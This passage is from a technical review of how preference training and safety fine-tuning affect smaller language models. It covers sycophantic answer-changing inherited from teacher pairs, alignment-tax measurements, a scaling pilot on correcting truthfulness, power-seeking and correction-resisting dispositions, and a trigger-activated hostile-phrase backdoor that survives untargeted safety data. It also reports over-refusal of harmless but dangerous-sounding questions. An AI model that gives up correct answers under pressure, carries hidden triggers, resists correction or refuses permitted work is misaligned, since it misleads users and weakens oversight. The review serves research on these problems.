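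The starting model differs too. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model had trained on about 2.3 million SFT examples before more imitation began to hurt. Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning was still gaining from distillation just before its DPO stage, and a model trained on a few thousand traces is probably further from the point where imitation hurts. For such a model, SFT on the chosen traces could well beat DPO. Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected answers, is far weaker than a 7-billion-parameter student, but a 1-billion-parameter student may write traces of similar quality. That similarity could help, since DPO would make mistakes the student actually makes less likely, but none of Ai2's comparisons tested it.

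These objections are reasons not to copy the learning rate, the number of epochs or the assumption that more SFT would not help, but they are much weaker reasons to change the order of the stages or to avoid pairs with a clear difference in quality. Retuning also takes little compute with so little data. Training for one epoch on 5,000 pairs with each of nine combinations of learning rate and β processes 45,000 pairs in total, less than a quarter of the number in Olmo 3's preference data.

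## Tests of safety behaviour after preference training

Training on pairs of answers that clearly differ in quality improved Olmo 3's reasoning, but the two models that write the answers also differ in habits unrelated to quality. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested whether one of these habits, sycophantic agreement, passes to the trained model.

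### Giving up a correct answer under pressure

Sycophantic agreement here means abandoning a correct answer because the user objects. Blank and colleagues asked multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and then had the user dispute the answer. They used eleven challenges, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake", none of which named a different answer. Every model in the study answered all 1,000 questions correctly at first, so any changed answer went from right to wrong.

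The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model changed its answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. Nearly all of the increase came at the DPO stage.

The preference data contained no overt examples of this behaviour. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 pairs were conversations of several turns. A user corrected a fact in just 11 of them, and the model did not give up a correct answer in any of those 11. A judge model found that about 6% of the chosen answers and about 6% of the rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one of the two answers endorsed a false claim, it was the rejected answer 89% of the time.

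A small group of bad pairs did not cause the rise in sycophancy either. Blank and colleagues found the pairs most associated with it, using a method that had worked for another unwanted behaviour, but removing 60,000 of these pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

### The teachers' rates as a predictor

About half of the pairs were delta-learning pairs, with Qwen3-32B's answer as the preferred one and Qwen3-0.6B's as the rejected one. Training on these alone raised the rate to 38.1%. For most of the other pairs, GPT-4.1 picked the better and worse answers from those of 23 models, and training on these pairs alone gave a rate of 21.1%.

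The DPO loss suggests why the choice of teachers matters. Suppose teacher $C$ writes every chosen answer and teacher $R$ every rejected one. Given two answers, the log-odds that $y_1$ is the chosen one are

$$\log\frac{p_C(y_1)}{p_R(y_1)}-\log\frac{p_C(y_2)}{p_R(y_2)}$$

The best DPO margin equals these log-odds, so the implicit reward approaches $\log(p_C/p_R)$, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. An answer that $C$ gives twice as often as $R$ has a reward of log 2, regardless of its quality. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted the student's rate of sycophantic agreement from $\ln(s_C/s_R)$, where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the teachers' rates.

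To test this, they trained 15 more students from the same SFT model with different pairs of teachers. The log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table gives some of the results.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen teacher's rate | Rejected teacher's rate | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6% | 0.6% | 3.1 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6% | 5.3% | 0.9 | 15.8% |
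| Llama 3 8B over 1B | 44.9% | 24.2% | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4% | 27.1% | 0.5 | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3% | 6.7% | −0.2 | 24.5% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1% | 46.4% | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Llama 3 1B over 8B | 24.2% | 44.9% | −0.6 | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6% | 13.6% | −3.1 | 0.6% |

In the first row, the student gives in almost three times as often as the teacher it was meant to resemble. Training overshot the teacher's rate, as it did in the experiment with bold headings.

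The predictor is less precise than the 76% suggests. Large gaps between the teachers' sycophancy rates clearly have an effect, but small ones predict little. Six of the teacher pairs include Qwen3-0.6B, whose rate is so low that these pairs lie at the two ends of the scale. Among the other ten pairs, the predictor explains only about 19% of the variation, calculated from the published rates. Teacher size is also confounded with sycophancy, because the larger Qwen3 and Llama models tend to give in more often. In OLMo 2, the larger model gives in less often, and the students followed the teachers' rates rather than their sizes. But when Qwen3 14B was the chosen teacher and 4B the rejected one, the student's rate doubled even though 14B was slightly less sycophantic than 4B.

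Reversing the labels, so that Qwen3-0.6B wrote the chosen answers, cut the student's rate to 0.6%. This is good evidence that the direction of the pairs matters, but the reversed model is a poor one to copy because its MMLU accuracy fell from 56.3% to 39.3%. Part of the drop came from answers that hit the 16-token limit before giving a letter, which happened on up to 21% of questions. Among answers with a readable letter, accuracy was still only about 50%, compared with 57% for the SFT model.

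SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other preference losses, including IPO, SimPO and APO-zero, raised it at least as much as DPO did. A loss on pairs amplifies any difference between the two teachers, rather than just copying some of the chosen teacher's behaviour as SFT does.

DPO does not always have this effect. The rate for Tülu 3's official 8-billion-parameter model fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO on chosen and rejected answers from a mixed pool. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, the rate rose to 27.0%.

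The wording of the challenge also matters. In a second test, the user named a specific wrong option, and the Olmo model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO. The rate before DPO was already so high that it had almost no room to rise. The main result concerns only whether a model drops its answer when nobody suggests another one.

### Would a smaller student inherit the habit?

All the students had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effect is untested in smaller models, but several things suggest that they could inherit it too. The argument about log-ratios does not involve the student's size. SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters, would be an obvious model to test because its reasoning mode used the same two delta-learning teachers as Olmo. Its loss, APO-zero, also gave a rate of 32.4% in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model with Olmo's full preference data.

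In a constrained setting, smaller datasets and pairs made from the student's own rollouts also reduce the risk. With random subsets of the delta-learning pairs, the rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. One epoch on 5,000 pairs would probably change it very little, although many epochs might change it more. Pairs made from the student's own rollouts have no gap between teachers, because one model writes both answers. Correct and incorrect rollouts could still differ in other habits, but a checker at least labels them by correctness, which the developer wants.

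How often a small model gives in to a user's challenge before DPO is hard to predict from its size. When the user challenged an answer without naming an alternative, the Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters gave in 24%, 26% and 45% of the time, so the smaller ones looked more robust. When the user named a wrong option, the rates were 97%, 98% and 75%, and the largest model gave in least. A team that tests its model with only one type of challenge could draw the wrong conclusion about the effect of size.

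### The capability cost of alignment

As Canale recounts, Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that reinforcement learning from human feedback lowered the benchmark scores of models below about 10 billion parameters and raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion. People still cite this as a reason to expect small models to lose capability in alignment training. But the method was not DPO, and the threshold does not fit later results. DPO improved the average score of Tülu 3 at 8 billion parameters and lowered the MATH score at 405 billion.

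*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) measured the harmful side effects of a DPO-style loss on Qwen3.5-4B, a model near the top of the small range. Yuan used LoRA to train the model on 549 pairs about company filings, with a loss that combined length-normalized DPO and an SFT term. In about a third of the pairs, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. In the rest, the chosen answer was a detailed analysis of about 200 words, and the rejected answer was a shortened version with the figures and dates removed. Yuan repeated the run with eight seeds and tested the resulting models on three tasks that required exact output formats.

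| Task | Covered by the pairs | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Extract three fields from a passage | No | −0.55 |
| Write a tool call | Yes | −3.5 |
| Answer with one of five labels | No | −30 |

The drop in performance depended almost entirely on the task. Labelling, which needs the shortest output, was harmed most by pairs that rewarded long answers. Yuan suggests that the match between a task's format and the preferred style explains the pattern, but three tasks are too few to establish that. The extraction passages also shared many companies and sections with the training data, which may have limited the drop on that task.

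The SFT term kept the chosen answers about as likely as before, and over 96% of the growth in the margin came from the rejected answers becoming less likely. Preventing likelihood displacement was therefore not enough to protect the other tasks. Yuan did not run a version without the SFT term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it.

Measured accuracy also depended on the scoring method here. At an intermediate checkpoint, extraction accuracy was 61.6% under strict matching but 98.8% when "Item 1" and "1" counted as the same answer. The experiment used no safety data and only one model size, so it cannot show whether a larger model would have lost less.

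### A preregistered pilot from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Canale tested the effect of size directly, in an experiment with hypotheses and decision rules registered in advance. The pilot measured how much training compute it takes to bring an unwanted behaviour down to a fixed level, and fitted a power law:

$$B(N)=a\,N^{\alpha}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $B$ is the compute needed to correct the behaviour, which Canale calls the alignment burden. If α is below 1, the burden grows more slowly than model size. If α is above 1, the correction takes a growing share of a compute budget that is proportional to model size.

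The pilot used seven Qwen2.5 base models and tested three behaviours with two-choice questions. The targets were at most 10% false answers for truthfulness and at most 5% risky answers for stated dispositions, such as wanting power or resisting correction. For sycophancy, the model could side with the user's stated view at most 55% of the time (50% is neutral). To meet any target, a model also had to keep its MMLU accuracy within two points of its starting value.

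| Behaviour | Exponent α | Interval used for the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Burden grows more slowly than the model |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |

With an exponent of 0.48, a model ten times as large needs about three times the compute and 30% as many training examples. The interval for the sycophancy exponent includes values above and below 1. The sycophancy estimate also depended on a single run at 72 billion parameters, which needed far more examples than the smaller models did. Canale later added two runs at that size, and both met the target quickly. The sycophancy exponent dropped to 0.83, but the verdict remained undetermined.

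This training was a form of SFT, not DPO, because each example had one target answer and no rejected one. It used LoRA on compressed weights. For sycophancy, the target was the model's own answer to the same question when the prompt left out the user's opinion. Training on preference pairs, as DPO does, could give different scaling exponents.

The truthfulness result is also weaker than its exponent suggests. Before training, 53% of the smallest model's answers were false, compared with 12% of the largest model's, so the large models started close to the target. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with both measured the same way, and the verdict became undetermined. The dispositions result barely changed under this test.

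The 0.5-billion-parameter model met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs, because its MMLU accuracy fell further during the correction than the accuracy rule allowed. No larger model had this problem. In a replication on Qwen3 base models, the 0.6-billion-parameter model never met either target. This resembles the finding from 2022, but the boundary is now between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters instead of near 10 billion. All sizes used the same learning rate, so a lower one might have avoided the problem in the smallest models.

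### Why fits on small models can mislead

Canale also proved that a power law fitted to small models can underestimate the burden at larger sizes. The proof assumes that the total burden is a sum of power laws with different exponents. Terms with low exponents can dominate at small sizes, but the curve steepens as models grow because the term with the highest exponent comes to dominate.

Suppose the burden is $9N^{0.3}+N^{1.2}$, with $N$ in billions of parameters. It is 10 at 1 billion, 33.8 at 10 billion and 287 at 100 billion. A power law through the first two points has an exponent of 0.53 and predicts 114 at 100 billion, less than half the true value.

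The same curvature causes errors when extrapolating from large models to small ones. A line through the two larger models has an exponent of 0.93 and predicts a burden of 4 at 1 billion parameters, but the true value is 10. Extrapolating in this direction therefore also makes safety training seem easier than it is.

It is less certain whether real burdens behave like this. In the pilot, the exponents for truthfulness and dispositions rose to 0.18 and 0.71 when Canale left out the models below 3 billion parameters, as the argument predicts. However, a fit on small models can instead overestimate if one part of the burden levels off or disappears as models grow.

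The result was different for a hidden behaviour. Canale trained Qwen2.5 chat models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to write a hostile phrase whenever a secret trigger appeared. When the safety data included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behaviour at every size. Without the trigger, up to 4,096 examples removed it only in the 3-billion-parameter model. Developers who can fix visible problems with few examples therefore learn little about how hard it would be to fix problems they do not know to look for.

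### Safety training of distilled reasoning models

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answer many harmful requests, so several groups have trained the models to refuse them. The reasoning ability lost in this training is usually called the *safety tax*. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the same model before safety training.

In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest comparison across model sizes, though they used SFT, not DPO. They trained five distilled models on the same 1,000 examples, in which DeepSeek-R1 reasons about a written safety policy before answering a harmful request. They then measured safety on four benchmarks and reasoning on five.

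| Model | Safe answers | Average reasoning | MMLU-Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% → 90.3% | 44.2 → 43.0 | 34.5 → 33.2 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% → 93.3% | 60.4 → 57.4 | 49.3 → 49.8 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% → 94.6% | 56.3 → 55.2 | 49.2 → 49.5 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% → 95.6% | 70.2 → 68.8 | 65.5 → 65.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% → 96.1% | 74.8 → 76.1 | 70.0 → 71.2 |

Safety improved most in the smallest model, which had the lowest safety score before training. The average reasoning scores show no clear trend with size, and they are noisy because AIME counts for a fifth of each average. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved two fewer AIME problems after training, and without AIME its average would have risen slightly.

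MMLU-Pro has 12,102 questions, so its scores are less noisy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.3 points and the 32-billion one gained 1.2, each about three standard errors by the rule of thumb used earlier. The models in between barely changed. This again fits a small loss for the smallest model and none for the larger ones, but there was only one run per model.

Results with another dataset, SafeChain, are less consistent. With 1,000 SafeChain examples, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models both lost just under two points on MMLU-Pro. With 40,000 examples, the smaller model lost 2.4 points and the larger lost 0.6.

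Smaller models also depended more on the safety reasoning in the training data. When Wang and colleagues removed the reasoning traces and kept only the final answers, the share of safe answers fell from 90.3% to 54.1% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 93.3% to 79.2% at 7 billion and from 94.6% to 89.5% at 8 billion. Training also made the models refuse some harmless questions that sounded dangerous. Adding as many as 915 examples of such questions reduced these refusals but lowered the share of safe answers by 3.7 points.

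Safety datasets of the same size can have very different effects. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a short fixed thought and an immediate refusal. Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%, but average reasoning accuracy dropped from 63.4% to 32.5%. Training instead on 1,000 SafeChain examples, which contain long reasoning traces, reduced accuracy only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers were still harmful.

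Both studies trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Its GPQA score fell by 15 points with the fixed refusals and rose by 5 with the STAR-1 data. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher than the STAR-1 study, so the data may not explain the whole 20-point difference. Still, the differences between model sizes in the STAR-1 results are all much smaller than that.

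One explanation is that a model loses reasoning ability when the safety data differ from its own writing. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this by rewriting safety data in the target model's own style. Compared with ordinary SFT, training on the rewritten data improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% for the fixed refusals and 21.2% for another dataset. Models also lost more reasoning ability the more the data differed from their own output. These results support using on-policy data for safety as well as for mathematics.

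Fewer studies have tested preference losses for this purpose. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared reinforcement learning with SFT and with contrastive pivot optimization, a preference-based method from the earlier R2D project. On a 7-billion-parameter distilled model, reinforcement learning had the best results on every reasoning benchmark. With the STAR-1 data, reinforcement learning also scored higher than SFT on two safety tests, 0.78 against 0.76 and 0.66 against 0.59. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that R2D made 7- and 8-billion-parameter models much harder to attack but consistently lowered their reasoning scores.

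*Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) adapts DPO by using a judge model to score the reasoning and the final response separately. Models trained this way resisted attacks better than reasoning models with strong benchmark scores, so better reasoning alone does not make a model safer. The Phi-4 reasoning models did particularly badly. The most direct warning about ordinary DPO on a small model is still the experiment in which preference pairs meant to increase refusals made a 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse less. That model did not write long reasoning traces. A team applying DPO to a model that does would need to measure refusals before and after training, even if the preference pairs contain only mathematics.
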